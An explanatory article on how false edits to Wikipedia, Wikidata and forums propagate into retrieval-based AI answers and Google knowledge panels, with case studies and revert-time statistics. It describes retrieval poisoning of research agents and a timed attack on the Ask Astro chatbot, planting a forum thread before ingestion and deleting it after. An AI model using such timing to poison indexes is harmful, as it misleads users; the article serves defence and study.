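# How AI systems respond when a trusted reference source is corrupted

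## How an error in a reference source reaches an AI answer

A retrieval-based system is an AI system that looks up documents or records when someone asks a question and builds its answer from them. AI search tools work this way, and so do many chatbots that answer from a company's own manuals. The language model, the program that writes the answer, is trained on a fixed body of text that contains nothing about later events. Looking things up supplies that newer information, but it also makes the answer depend on what the page contained when the system read it.

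An upstream source is an outside collection of information that a system relies on but does not control. Wikipedia is the best known. Other examples are Wikidata (its sister database of structured facts), OpenStreetMap and forums such as Reddit, and members of the public can write to all of them. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured how much some AI tools rely on user-generated pages like these. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics to "deep-research agents", which run many web searches and then write a report with citations. User-generated pages made up 17 to 23 percent of everything that three open-source agents retrieved, and 12.1 percent of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research. The same few pages also appeared repeatedly. For example, one agent retrieved a single YouTube video for all 11 questions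 in a group about comparing products.

An operator treats a source as *trusted* when its system uses the source's statements without a second check, whether or not the source is reliable. For example, in *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, the security firm Trail of Bits found that an open-source support chatbot for users of the software Apache Airflow gave forum threads and user comments the same authority as the official documentation. The chatbot's only filter skipped answers from the forum Stack Overflow with a score of zero or lower.

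The errors discussed here enter at runtime, after the model is deployed, and leave its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) unchanged. False training data is a separate problem because it alters the weights, and deleting a stored page can't undo that. Prompt injection is also separate. It hides commands in documents to make the model do something, whereas a corrupted reference page contains an ordinary but false sentence.

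### One wrong year, from the page to the user

In an invented example, the Calder Bay Maritime Museum opened in 1962, and its Wikipedia article gives that year until somebody changes it to 1926. Saving the edit creates a new revision, a version of the page with its own identifier and timestamp. The earlier revision, with the correct year, stays in the page's history. When a volunteer undoes the edit, the revision with the wrong year normally stays there too, publicly visible.

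The system then ingests the source, which means it copies new or changed content into its own index or database. Ask Astro, the chatbot that Trail of Bits audited, runs automated jobs that download each source and push the text into a database. If such a job runs while the article reads 1926, the operator has its own copy of the error, and perhaps two if the software also keeps the raw download.

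The system then usually splits a long page into passages and indexes them. For each passage, a model computes an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly captures meaning, so passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. Ask Astro's database sends the text to OpenAI for this step and saves the result locally. The index then holds a passage containing "1926" and its embedding. Many pipelines let neighbouring passages overlap, so the sentence containing "1926" may appear in two of them.

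Now a user asks when the museum opened. Ask Astro uses a language model to reword the question in two ways, and the database returns the passages whose embeddings are closest. A second model sorts these by relevance, and a filter removes any that seem irrelevant. These steps all select for relevance, and a sentence with the wrong opening year is as relevant as one with the right year, so it gets through. The operator's logs may also keep another copy of the passage.

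The surviving passages go into the model's context window, the text from which it composes its reply, and the model writes that the museum opened in 1926. The reply may well link to the Wikipedia article. The conversation now also contains a copy of the passage, which the model can use to answer follow-up questions without a new lookup. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation describes how developers can reuse fetched pages across the turns of a conversation.

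Some operators add an answer cache, which stores finished answers and reuses them for the same or similar questions. The next person to ask about the museum gets 1926 from the cache, even if the operator has repaired the index. Finally, a user may copy the answer somewhere else, such as a travel blog, where the operator can't correct it.

When the volunteer restores 1962 on Wikipedia, later copies don't update automatically. Trail of Bits found this weakness in Ask Astro, which had no process for removing text from its database after the source deleted it, and rated it high in severity. An attacker who knew the ingestion schedule could post a fake forum thread just before a run and delete it just after. Moderators would then find nothing, but the chatbot would keep using the text. Trail of Bits recommended that operators automatically apply every source deletion and update to the database.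 It also recommended that people review the database itself, since forum moderators may not share the operator's goals.

### Live pages, stored indexes and fact databases

The system's design determines how much of that path applies. A **live fetch** reads the page when the user asks, so in principle the first answer after the repair gives the right year. OpenAI's *Web search* page for developers lists "live" as the default mode, alongside a "cached" mode that searches only saved content.

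A fetch tool may keep old copies of pages. Anthropic warns that its tool caches pages and may not return the latest version, though each result includes the time of retrieval. Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a likely case. Anthropic's model Claude gave a limit in the chat program Slack as 101 rows and 10,000 characters, while Slack's documentation gave 201 rows and 20,000. Claude linked to the correct page but repeated the old figures each time the writer switched models and asked again. The writer thought the cache was the most probable cause. Nobody had tampered with the documentation, but if a false statement stayed in the cache after the page was corrected, Claude would likewise give a wrong answer with a link to a page that contradicts it.

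A system that uses a **periodically refreshed index** answers from pages its operator collected earlier. Ask Astro works this way, as does the option described in OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, which is for organisations with strict data rules. OpenAI updates some pages quickly but doesn't guarantee when it will refresh any particular address, and a result may not show when OpenAI stored the page. A user who reads "1926" there may be unable to tell whether the copy predates the correction.

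Operators also hold different copies of the same page. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers run an OpenAI model whose searches use only Amazon's own index and cache. If OpenAI removed the museum's page from its index, the same model on Amazon's service could still give the wrong year.

A **structured fact database** stores the claim without the page it came from. The largest public example is Google's Knowledge Graph, which holds facts about people, places and things. In 2020 Google put the total at 500 billion facts about five billion subjects. The database feeds knowledge panels, the information boxes that appear beside or among search results. Google's *About knowledge panels* explains that software generates these panels automatically from sources across the web. The museum's opening year would be stored as a value in a field, and the sentence around it and its footnote may not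 be copied with it. An operator who later wants to find the bad revision therefore depends on whatever record the database kept of where the value came from.

Google says Wikipedia is a commonly cited source among hundreds, and it has automatic systems meant to stop inaccuracies from appearing. A trade-press item, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2020), quotes Danny Sullivan of Google on vandalism: "there are protections in place", though imperfect ones, and he would not be more specific. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which changes get a second check. Anyone can report an error that does appear, and the museum could claim its own panel and suggest the right year. Google may then remove a fact that is demonstrably false, but its help page gives no deadline.

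### Four ways a source goes wrong

Vandalism is a deliberate bad edit, often made on impulse and without supporting evidence. A planned hoax takes more work and sometimes includes fake evidence elsewhere. According to onyxdigital in *The correction runs on a different clock*, DuckDuckGo's AI answer tool falsely announced two deaths in June 2026 after combining a Reddit hoax, a fabricated local news site and an unrelated real report. An attacker can also hijack the account of someone whose changes normally get little scrutiny, such as an experienced editor or an employee with write access to the company handbook that a chatbot reads.

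Some errors are honest mistakes. Someone copying a date from a brochure could easily turn 1962 into 1926. If a chatbot repeats the wrong date, a travel blog copies it from the chatbot, and a Wikipedia editor cites the blog in good faith, the error now has a citation to support it. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this loop "citogenesis" in 2011, before language models had any part in it.

In all four cases, the first step is to stop showing the false statement. The passage in the index is the same whoever typed it, and users would keep seeing the false date, 1926, while the operator worked out a motive. Motive matters later, when the operator decides how widely to check for other errors. If an account was hijacked, everything it changed is suspect. After a planned hoax, the pages that seem to confirm the claim are suspect too. Comparing sources may not expose a hardened mistake, because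 several of them now agree on it.

### Detection, containment and recovery

Trail of Bits argues that a perfect automatic test for misleading posts is mathematically impossible, and that any useful retrieval-based system will index some bad content. Operators therefore also need a plan for dealing with false statements that get through, and they can adapt one from computer security. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, groups the work under Detect, Respond and Recover.

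*Detection* means finding and analysing a possible problem. In the museum example, a person or program notices that a long-standing year has changed. *Containment*, the first part of the response, means preventing the incident from spreading. The operator stops the system from using the passage and from serving cached answers built on it. Nelson and colleagues add a step called *eradication*, which removes whatever would let the problem persist, in this case the leftover copies. *Recovery* restores normal service. Under the guide, organisations should check a backup for damage before restoring from it, then check the restored system before putting it back online. An operator who reloads the museum's page without checking it may load 1926 again.

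The guide also warns that an organisation that doesn't assess the size of an incident, or does so superficially, may let the trouble continue indefinitely in places it never examined. This can easily happen when there are half a dozen copies of a wrong year. Someone might fix the index, test one question, get the correct year, 1962, and close the case while other users still get 1926 from the answer cache.

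The plan borrowed from NIST is an imperfect fit. NIST's definition of an incident covers harm done "without lawful authority" and breaches of security or acceptable-use policy. Vandalism would probably count because it breaks Wikipedia's rules, but an honest mistake breaks no rule, even though it does the same damage to the answer. The guide also mostly assumes that an organisation can repair what was attacked. Here the original error is on someone else's site, although the operator's staff can edit Wikipedia like anyone else.

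### Two clocks

The harm a bad edit does depends on two repair times. The first, the time to revert, runs from the bad edit to its removal from the source. The second runs from when the AI system takes in the error until the last answer containing it is gone. Exposure, the time during which users see the false statement, depends on the second. It can begin after the source has been corrected, if the operator downloaded the page before the repair and put the new index into service afterwards.

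How long the source stays wrong still matters, because it affects how likely the system is to pick up the error. Suppose the museum's page is wrong for twenty minutes. An index that reloads the page once a day will usually miss the error, but if it catches it, it may keep it until the next day. A system that fetches the page live, with no cache, repeats the error to everyone who asks during those twenty minutes and to nobody afterwards. An attacker who knows when the index reloads can time the error so that the index picks it up, as in the forum-thread attack on Ask Astro.

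Outsiders can usually see when a reference source was corrected, but not when a system that draws on it was. In August 2026, a false Wikipedia edit led Google to show Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as dead. *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* (Kolbe, Bri and colleagues, 2026) could report that the edit had lasted 42 minutes, because Wikipedia records the time of every change. tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died* noted that Google's panel took longer to correct, and that no public timestamp shows when the date of death disappeared. The onyxdigital essay proposes that any system drawing on a correctable source should publish its own correction time.

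## Documented cases of false edits reaching search results

Google and Apple have not published correction times, so the evidence for how long each showed a false statement comes from screenshots, reporters' enquiries and short company statements. In a few cases, this evidence is enough to set upper and lower limits on the duration.

### Sam Altman's date of death, August 2026

The vandal rewrote the opening of Altman's English Wikipedia biography in the past tense to say that he had been assassinated in Seattle that day. According to onyxdigital, the same edit added a date of death to the infobox, the box of key facts at the top of the article. One of Wikipedia's automated tools flagged the change as a possible unsourced addition to a living person's biography, but the text stayed up until a volunteer removed it.

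tbreak gives the first four times in the table. The last comes from a Google post on X, which McNeal (2026), in *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*, quotes in full. X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number, and this one works out at about 16:07.

| Time (UTC), 12 August 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:47 | An editor saves the false version of the article |
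| 10:29 | A volunteer reverts it |
| 12:36 | A user posts a screenshot of Google's panel with a date of death |
| 12:39 | A second account puts the date back on Wikipedia, and editors remove it within minutes |
| About 16:07 | Google posts that the date is "no longer appearing" |

The two Wikipedia times, 09:47 and 10:29, are well supported, since they appear in two reports that rely on different sources. tbreak uses a reconstruction by the trade site Search Engine Watch, and InternetUA's *Пошук Google "вбив" CEO OpenAI* (2026), a Ukrainian report, relies on Business Insider. Accounts differ slightly on how long the edit lasted. tbreak and Tech Brew's *Boeing's coin-sized headache* (2026) give about 41 minutes, and Kolbe and colleagues give 42. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, said that volunteers had reverted the day's bad edits in 1 to 43 minutes. Rounding could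 explain these differences, since the two times, given without seconds, are consistent with any span between 41 and 43 minutes.

If the screenshot was current, Google's panel was still wrong 2 hours and 7 minutes after the repair on Wikipedia. According to Google's post, the date no longer appeared by 16:07, 5 hours and 38 minutes after the repair. On those assumptions, the panel stayed wrong after the correction for between three and eight times as long as the original edit had lasted. It is not known when the panel first went wrong.

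The lower limit depends on a single screenshot. tbreak reports when the user posted it, but the user may have taken it earlier. For example, the user could have captured the panel at 10:20 and posted the screenshot two hours later, even if Google had corrected the panel at 10:35.

Repeat vandalism also makes the delay harder to calculate. Kolbe and colleagues write that several temporary accounts briefly restored the claim shortly after the first revert. If one did so before 12:36, Google may have picked up that later version, and the true delay would be shorter. The 12:39 edit came too late to explain the screenshot, but it could have kept the false date in the panel longer.

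The article's history shows 22 edits that day, compared with five earlier in August, each on a different date, according to 凤凰网's *维基百科信息遭恶意篡改，谷歌搜索误显示OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼死讯* (2026), a Chinese news report. Wikipedia's administrators responded by semi-protecting the page, which limited editing to accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits.

The false date came from the Knowledge Graph, Google's structured fact database. Google's AI Overviews, the answers a language model writes at the top of some searches, were not involved, and onyxdigital could not establish that any language model repeated the claim after the revert. However, a retrieval-based AI system that looked up Altman in such a database would have received the same false date.

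It is not known how the date got into the database. McNeal suspects that Google's software scraped the article at the wrong moment. Google said only that vandalism of public sources "can affect the information that appears in Search", and that nobody at the company had made the change by hand.

The panel gave a date of death, but its overview still described Altman as the current chief executive of OpenAI. McNeal says the overview came from Wikipedia, where the vandal had put the opening into the past tense. Google had therefore probably taken the date and the overview from different revisions of the article, or taken the date from another source that had copied it. As onyxdigital points out, no check caught the contradiction.

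### The California Republican Party, May 2018

On the morning of 31 May 2018, less than a week before California's primary election, Google's panel for the California Republican Party listed "Nazism" as an ideology. VICE News was the first to report this and asked Google about it, and the company removed the listing later that day. By then the party's Wikipedia article no longer contained the word.

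Press accounts disagree about how long the article had contained the word. Poynter (2018), the website of an American journalism institute, reported that someone added it at about 07:40 UTC on 31 May and that it was gone within a minute. If so, Google was very unlucky, and waiting a few minutes before using new edits would have prevented the error. But according to CBS News' *Wikipedia Blamed For Google Linking California GOP To Nazism* (2018), an Associated Press report, an anonymous user added the word on 24 May and another editor removed it a week later, in which case a short delay would not have helped.

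The longer account is almost certainly right. IVN (2018), a news site, cites a data scientist, Matt Bently, as saying that the text was inserted at 10:52 on 23 May and removed at 12:40 on 31 May. Both times are Pacific and lack "am" or "pm". If they mean 10:52 pm and 12:40 am, they convert to 05:52 UTC on 24 May and 07:40 UTC on 31 May. The first matches the Associated Press's date, and the second is the time Poynter gives for the insertion, so Poynter seems to have mistaken the removal for the original edit.

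The "within a minute" figure may come from a different edit, since the Associated Press mentions a similar change that Thursday afternoon, which someone reverted a minute later. MacSurfer's *The Real Reason Google Search Labeled the California GOP as Nazis* also reports that the edit was live from 24 to 30 May. By IVN's times, the word stayed up for seven days and nearly two hours.

A statement from Wikimedia may explain why nobody removed the vandalism sooner. In Engadget's *Google search showed ‘Nazism’ as a California Republican Party ideology* (2018), the foundation says it was not visible to readers "in the text of the article". Wikimedia may have meant only that the word was in the infobox, or the word may have been hidden in a link. A Wikipedia link can display one phrase and lead to an article with a different name, so a person sees the phrase while software can read the destination.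 If that happened here, volunteers looking at the finished page had little chance of spotting the edit.

In this case too, the panel stayed wrong after the source was repaired. The vandalism was removed at 00:40 California time, and VICE News found the panel still wrong on Thursday morning. Google had corrected it by the end of the day, so the error lasted some hours after the repair but less than a day. Quartz thought that Google might have displayed the error for up to a week in total. Fortune (2018) reported that Google regretted that the vandalism had "briefly" appeared, but Google did not say when it appeared or for how long.

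Google told reporters that the panel "would have been fixed systematically once we processed the removal from Wikipedia", and that staff had sped this up after noticing the problem. So Google's correction normally has to wait until its software processes Wikipedia's correction.

Quartz noticed that Google had stopped showing any ideology for the California Republicans, though it still showed the field for the state's Democrats. Google's quick fix was to remove the whole field before it had a correct value to put there.

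Quartz also looked at other edits from the same internet address and found that the user had added "Fascism, Promoting Racism" to the stated purpose of Turning Point USA, a right-wing non-profit group. Quartz checked Wikipedia's public records on the day of the story, and Google could have made the same check while the false ideology was still live.

### Google's figures on vandalism

Google told Poynter in 2018 that more than 99.9 percent of the Wikipedia edits that appear in knowledge panels aren't vandalism. This figure is a share of the edits displayed, not the share of vandalism that Google stops. Wikimedia estimated in the same article that about 2.5 percent of edits are vandalism, so roughly 97.5 percent of displayed edits would be fine even without a filter.

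The two figures together give a rough estimate of how much vandalism was stopped before Google displayed it. Of every 1,000 edits, about 25 would be vandalism. For the displayed edits to be 99.9 percent clean, only about one of those 25 could get through, so about 96 percent did not. This estimate assumes that vandals choose the same kinds of facts as other editors and that Google displays every good edit. The 96 percent also includes vandalism caught by Wikipedia's volunteers, who remove much of it before anyone else's software reads it.

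Google's 2020 post *Our latest investments in information quality in Search and News* makes the stronger claim that its improved systems detect 99 percent of potential vandalism cases. The post doesn't define "potential vandalism" or explain how Google counts the cases it misses. It also doesn't give the time detection takes or the number of good edits the systems wrongly flag.

Poynter put Wikipedia's edit rate at about 10 a second, or 864,000 a day. If 2.5 percent are vandalism, that makes 21,600 bad edits a day, and even a filter that misses only one in a hundred would let 216 through. Most of these would never appear in a panel, because they concern nothing that panels show or because a volunteer reverts them first. An embarrassing failure every year or two is therefore compatible with Google's figure, so a handful of famous cases cannot confirm or refute it.

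Google's public explanations have become shorter. In 2018 it said it had systems to catch vandalism before it affected search results, and that errors occasionally got through. It used almost the same words in 2023, after a false report about the rapper Eminem. Its 2026 post about Altman was two sentences long and did not mention these systems.

### Other cases, from 2005 to 2023

One Saturday in 2020, Apple's voice assistant, Siri, told users who asked about Israel's president that Reuven Rivlin was "the president of the Zionist occupation state". Israel's Channel 12, cited by the news agency JNS, attributed the answer to an edit made to Rivlin's Wikipedia page at 5:28 pm Eastern time. Siri gave the correct answer again within the hour, and Apple had not commented when JNS reported the story. That speed would make sense if Siri read Wikipedia more or less live. A Wikipedia administrator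 suggested that it did in iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia*, an article about an obscene picture that Siri showed in 2018.

In August 2022, users shared screenshots of a Google panel that gave a date of death for the Irish fighter Conor McGregor, who was alive. The fact-checking site Snopes ran the search itself on 5 August and got the same result. According to its article *No, Conor McGregor Did Not Die in August 2022* (2022), a vandal had edited the Spanish Wikipedia article the day before, so anyone watching only the English article would have missed the cause. A Wikimedia spokesperson added that vandalism sometimes stays cached in search results after volunteers have dealt with it on Wikipedia.

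Google's panel for Eminem gave his date of death as 10 December 2023. One Reddit user posted the result with a joke that he would die "tomorrow", so the panel apparently showed the date before it arrived. Google told Snopes (2023) that the issue "was resolved after our systems processed the correction on Wikipedia". This is the ordinary process Google had described in 2018, and Google did not mention staff speeding it up in this case.

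| Case | False text on Wikipedia | False result downstream | Who noticed | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Republican Party, 2018 | About 7 days | Some hours after the repair, under a day; start unknown | VICE News | Its filters missed the edit, and staff hurried the correction |
| Israel's president (Siri), 2020 | From 5:28 pm Eastern time | Corrected within the hour | Social-media users | No comment at the time |
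| Conor McGregor, 2022 | Vandalised on 4 August, on Spanish Wikipedia | Still wrong on 5 August, corrected later that day | Social-media users | The explanation came from Wikimedia |
| Eminem, 2023 | Length not reported | Length not reported | TikTok and Reddit users | Its filters missed the edit, and processing Wikipedia's correction fixed the panel |
| Sam Altman, 2026 | About 42 minutes | Probably 2 to 5½ hours after the repair | X and Reddit users | Not a manual change; vandalised sources can affect results |

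No company has said when its own false result appeared or disappeared. The clearest measurement of a downstream delay comes from the victim of a much older case. A hoax Wikipedia biography linking the American journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations stayed up from May to September 2005. According to onyxdigital, Seigenthaler recorded that the text remained on Answers.com and Reference.com for three weeks after Wikipedia corrected it. Google's delays in 2018 and 2026 were far shorter.

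In all five cases in the table, someone outside the company noticed the error first. This pattern partly reflects which errors become known at all. Altman, Eminem and McGregor are famous enough that thousands of people would immediately doubt a report of their death, and the California Republicans were days away from an election. Nathan Matias, then a researcher at Princeton University, told Poynter that the risk would be greater "on the fringes of knowledge and attention", where fewer people are looking. Onyxdigital suggests that a private person whom Google wrongly lists as dead might find out only when a relative rings or a bank refuses a transaction.

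The delays in the table may therefore be shorter than usual, because they come from cases in which the public complained within hours. In 2018, Google's staff also intervened to speed up the correction. An error about an obscure person or a small museum would probably have to wait for Google's ordinary processing, and the company has not said how long that takes.

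## How quickly Wikipedia removes bad edits

Editors removed the false text about Altman far sooner than the false text about the California Republicans. Wikimedia has measured how long thousands of other edits took to be reverted, and the time depends heavily on how obvious the damage is.

### Edit filters and ClueBot NG

Wikipedia's first defence is the edit filter, a rule that software applies to a change before saving it. *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes hosted at the Free University of Berlin, describes the most severe response as disallowing the edit, telling the editor and offering a way to report a mistake. A milder filter only warns the editor. A disallowed edit never becomes a revision, so no AI system can copy it, but the notes advise volunteers to disallow edits rarely and after thorough discussion.

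A filter also needs a pattern to match. Someone can write a rule against obscenities or against new accounts that blank whole pages, but no general rule would catch a false opening year of 1926 for the museum. Smaller Wikipedias have fewer people to write rules. At the time of the notes, 155 people managed filters on the English edition and four on the Catalan one.

An edit that passes the filters normally goes live at once. ClueBot NG, a program that volunteers built for English Wikipedia, then scores the edit and undoes it if the score passes a threshold, usually within seconds. reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and society, compares the bot to an email spam filter. The bot learns from examples of edits that people consider vandalism or acceptable, and it takes account of the user's past contributions.

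A bot's threshold for reverting an edit has to be high because nobody checks the decision first. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) suggests a precision of 90 to 99 percent, so that at most one revert in ten hits an edit that wasn't vandalism. At that setting, according to the paper, a classifier catches obvious vandalism, such as a blanked statement. People handle the less obvious cases.

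### The Revert Risk model

Wikimedia's Revert Risk models help people decide which of those cases to look at first. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that reads text in many languages. It compares a revision with the previous one and lists the text that the editor inserted, removed or changed. Language models trained on past edits score each piece of text, and another model scores the page title, since some subjects attract more reverts. A final classifier combines these scores with details such as the size of the change, the language and whether the editor was logged in. It then estimates the probability that somebody will revert the revision.

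The team trained the model on about 8.6 million revisions from the first half of 2022, in 47 languages, and tested it on about 1.1 million from the following week. The labels recorded only whether someone had reverted each revision. The team left out bot edits and edits that created new pages. It also left out reverts that the next edit undid, because in an "edit war" software can't easily tell the vandal from the person cleaning up.

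Given one reverted edit and one that stood, the model gave the reverted edit the higher score 88 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for ORES, the older system. When the team set the threshold to catch three quarters of the reverted edits, editors had reverted 28 percent of the edits the model flagged. At that threshold, the score can help people choose which edits to review first, but it is far too imprecise for automatic reverts. In a trial run, the median response took one second, and 95 percent of responses took four seconds or less.

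The model has no source to check a statement against, so a high score doesn't mean that the statement is false. The most influential of its 137 inputs was whether the author was anonymous. If a registered editor changed 1962 to 1926, the model would have little evidence that the edit was bad. The team excluded new pages, so the model doesn't cover entirely invented articles.

### Patrollers and protected pages

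Volunteers called patrollers review a feed of recent changes. Other editors keep watchlists, which alert them when someone changes a page they have chosen. PEN America, a free-expression group, lists programs that volunteers use to find and revert bad edits quickly, such as Huggle and Twinkle. Wikimedia Phabricator's *CRS*, a page on Wikimedia's public software tracker, sets out a plan to let patrollers filter the feed by Revert Risk score. A designer's page from Wikimedia Design describes software that automatically reverts edits likely to be damaging, with settings that each community can choose.

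When automated detection on Wikipedia went offline, vandalism stayed up for longer and readers viewed vandalised articles twice as often, according to earlier research cited by Sarabadani and colleagues.

Administrators can also protect a page, as they did with Altman's article after the damage. The level they chose would not stop a vandal willing to wait four days and make ten harmless edits first. Administrators also protected more and more articles about the 2024 US election over the year, according to *Essential work* (2024), by XiaoXiao-WMF, another page on Wikimedia's task site. Protection prevents bad edits instead of removing them sooner, so its benefit doesn't appear in the time to revert.

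### Times on US election articles

For the same project, Wikimedia researchers compiled a list of over 1,000 articles related to the election, including those on 100 senators and 432 members of the House of Representatives. They counted 142,538 revisions to these articles from January to October 2024. Editors reverted 13,523 of them, or 9.49 percent. Revert Risk scored 753 of the revisions at 0.95 or higher, and editors reverted 578 of those, or 77 percent.

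| | All reverted edits | Reverted edits scored 0.95 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 13,523 | 578 |
| A quarter were gone within | 418 seconds (7 minutes) | 32 seconds |
| Half were gone within | 5,502 seconds (1 hour 32 minutes) | 112 seconds |
| Three quarters were gone within | 70,517 seconds (19 hours 35 minutes) | 1,015 seconds (17 minutes) |

The right-hand column covers only about 4 percent of the reverts, and these are the easiest cases, since the model was trained on past reverts and gives its highest scores to edits that resemble them. The left-hand column is a better guide to the rest. A quarter of all reverted edits lasted more than 19 hours, which matters to any operator choosing how long to hold a new revision before using it.

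The Altman edit lasted about 42 minutes, longer than three quarters of the high-scoring edits that editors reverted, but less than half as long as the median reverted edit. The California edit lasted seven days, which would put it in the slowest quarter.

Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial governance under pressure*, found a similar split on the pages of US politicians during the same election. Editors responded quickly to high-risk edits, but problematic material with lower risk scores could stay up for long periods. The number of edits and their risk of being reverted rose around major political events, and were higher on Republican politicians' pages, particularly Donald Trump's, than on Democrats'.

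The team also read more than 1,700 edits and classed about 1 percent, or roughly 17, as overt misinformation. Even these tended to involve biased language more than factual errors. The election figures therefore probably reflect how quickly editors remove slanted or unwanted text, and are weaker evidence of how quickly they correct a wrong date.

### Other languages and the role of bots

In *Stats for election-related articles and edits (EU / India)*, Wikimedia researcher Pablo (2025) extended the analysis to the 2024 Indian and European Parliament elections. The "low-quality" edits in this table appear to be those with high Revert Risk scores, as in the US study.

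| Election and language | Edits | Reverted | Median time, all reverts | Low-quality edits | Of these, reverted | Median time, low-quality reverts | Low-quality edits reverted by bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, English | 31,723 | 19.0% | 4–5 hours | 303 | 82% | 3 minutes | 10% |
| India, Hindi | 1,166 | 18.7% | 2–3 hours | 121 | 69% | 2 hours | 0% |
| India, Marathi | 329 | 12.5% | 1–2 hours | 36 | 64% | 1–2 hours | 0% |
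| EU, English | 12,675 | 8.1% | 2 hours | 90 | 79% | 1–2 minutes | Unclear |
| EU, French | 7,170 | 6.7% | 19–20 minutes | 38 | 82% | 1–2 minutes | 6% or 7% |
| EU, Italian | 3,197 | 12.4% | 4–5 hours | 29 | 62% | 5–6 minutes | 0% |
| EU, Spanish | 2,380 | 18.9% | 3–4 minutes | 94 | 83% | 30 seconds | 37% |
| EU, Romanian | 422 | 6.6% | 4–5 hours | 8 | 100% | 25 seconds | 75% |

Pablo gives two bot figures for French and none for English in the European set, so one of the two may belong to English.

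Low-quality edits lasted a median of about 3 minutes on English Wikipedia and 2 hours on Hindi Wikipedia before editors reverted them. An AI system answering in Hindi from live Hindi articles could therefore repeat even a blatantly bad edit for much longer. Pablo suggests that the lack of moderation bots could explain the slower repairs in Hindi, Marathi and Italian. Repairs in Italian were the slowest of the five European editions.

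Bots probably explain only part of the gap with Hindi Wikipedia. ClueBot NG reverted about 30 of the 303 low-quality English edits in the Indian set, too few to bring the median down from hours to minutes, so people must have removed many of the others quickly. The median on Italian Wikipedia was 5 to 6 minutes, with no bot reverts. Differences in the number of active patrollers could explain much of the gap.

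The Hindi edits may also have been less blatant. The study classed about 10 percent of Hindi edits as low quality, compared with 1 percent of English ones. This gap could mean that Hindi Wikipedia gets more vandalism, or that the model gives high scores to milder edits in Hindi.

The case for bots is stronger in Spanish, where SeroBOT made nearly half of the low-quality reverts. Romanian has the shortest median time in the table, but it comes from only eight edits, and a bot reverted six of them. The lists of articles came from English Wikipedia, so the study may have missed local pages that have no English version.

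### What the times leave out

The median times to revert cover only edits that somebody reverted. In the US study, 175 of the 753 highest-scoring edits had no recorded revert. Pablo checked some of them and found that later editors had partly or completely removed the text in ways the software did not count as reverts. Others may have been acceptable edits that the model misjudged. The medians also leave out false statements that nobody ever questioned, so they are probably too short as estimates for all false statements.

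Many reverts also have nothing to do with vandalism. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025), a study of Wikidata, excluded edits that users had reverted themselves and edits from edit wars, which together made up 57.7 percent of the edits initially labelled "reverted". People usually undo their own edits quickly, so if the election counts include self-reverts, they make Wikipedia look faster at removing bad edits than it is.

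Small, believable errors have produced very different results. In 2006, Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* reported that Alexander Halavais, a professor, had planted subtle falsehoods, including an invented Oscar for a Disney film. Volunteers removed them all within three hours. Finding one may have led them to the rest, since patrollers can look up every edit an account has made.

infoDOCKET's *The Signpost Asks, “How Many More Hoaxes Will Wikipedia Find?”* (2014) describes a false claim that two college students added to an existing article. It stayed there for more than five years, and plenty of people noticed it without doubting it. It came to light only when one of the two, by then a journalist, admitted to it.

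In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, Magnus (2023) repeated a small test of how well Wikipedia corrects errors and found "surprisingly similar results". Newer tools may therefore not have helped much with errors like these.

*The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (Elebiary and Ciampaglia, 2023) describes an English article on Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Australian Aboriginal god, that survived for almost ten years before editors exposed and deleted it. On Chinese Wikipedia, a user called Zhemao wrote 206 fake entries about medieval Russian history between 2019 and 2022.

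*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016, cited in Elebiary and Ciampaglia) found that editors detected 92 percent of hoax Wikipedia articles within a day. About 1 percent lasted for more than a year, and the longer a hoax survived, the more likely it was to keep surviving. On average, hoaxes had fewer readers and fewer internal links than real articles. The study also found that people were not particularly good at telling hoaxes from genuine articles, and that a program did much better.

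The election studies cover articles that attracted heavy editing and increasing protection, so they can't show what happens on little-watched pages. If someone vandalised the museum's page, the wrong year might stay there until a visitor who knew the right one corrected it.

A statement on Wikipedia can also become unreliable without any edit to the page, when a journal retracts the paper it cites. Filters and bots that check only new edits miss this. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows withdrawn research, reports on a study that found citations to retracted papers tend to stay on Wikipedia for years.

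### Wikidata's defences

False statements on Wikidata can reach users too. Trokhymovych and colleagues recall a 2017 case in which someone changed Bulgaria's national anthem on Wikidata to the pop song "Despacito". iPhone users who asked for the country's anthem then got that title as the answer.

Like Wikipedia, Wikidata has watchlists, a feed of recent changes and volunteer patrollers. Its fixed fields also allow automatic checks that would be difficult in prose. Sarabadani and colleagues describe reports that list violations of rules for each type of statement, such as a cat recorded as a person's spouse. Another tool compares Wikidata's values with those in Wikipedia articles. A rule about dates could catch a museum listed as closing before it opened, but changing a year from 1962 to 1926 might break no rule.

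The Wikidata version of ORES relies mainly on details about the edit and its author, along with a few simple warning signs, such as a changed date of birth. The 2025 replacement turns each changed statement into text that a language model can process. To catch 99 percent of vandalism in the test data, patrollers would have to review 29 percent of edits with the new model and 55 percent with ORES.

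On Wikidata too, vandalism in names and descriptions lasted more than twice as long in other languages as in English, according to Trokhymovych and colleagues. They don't give the time to revert in minutes or hours, so it's unclear from their figures whether Wikidata removes vandalism faster or slower than Wikipedia. They also say that software should advise human moderators, who make the final decision.

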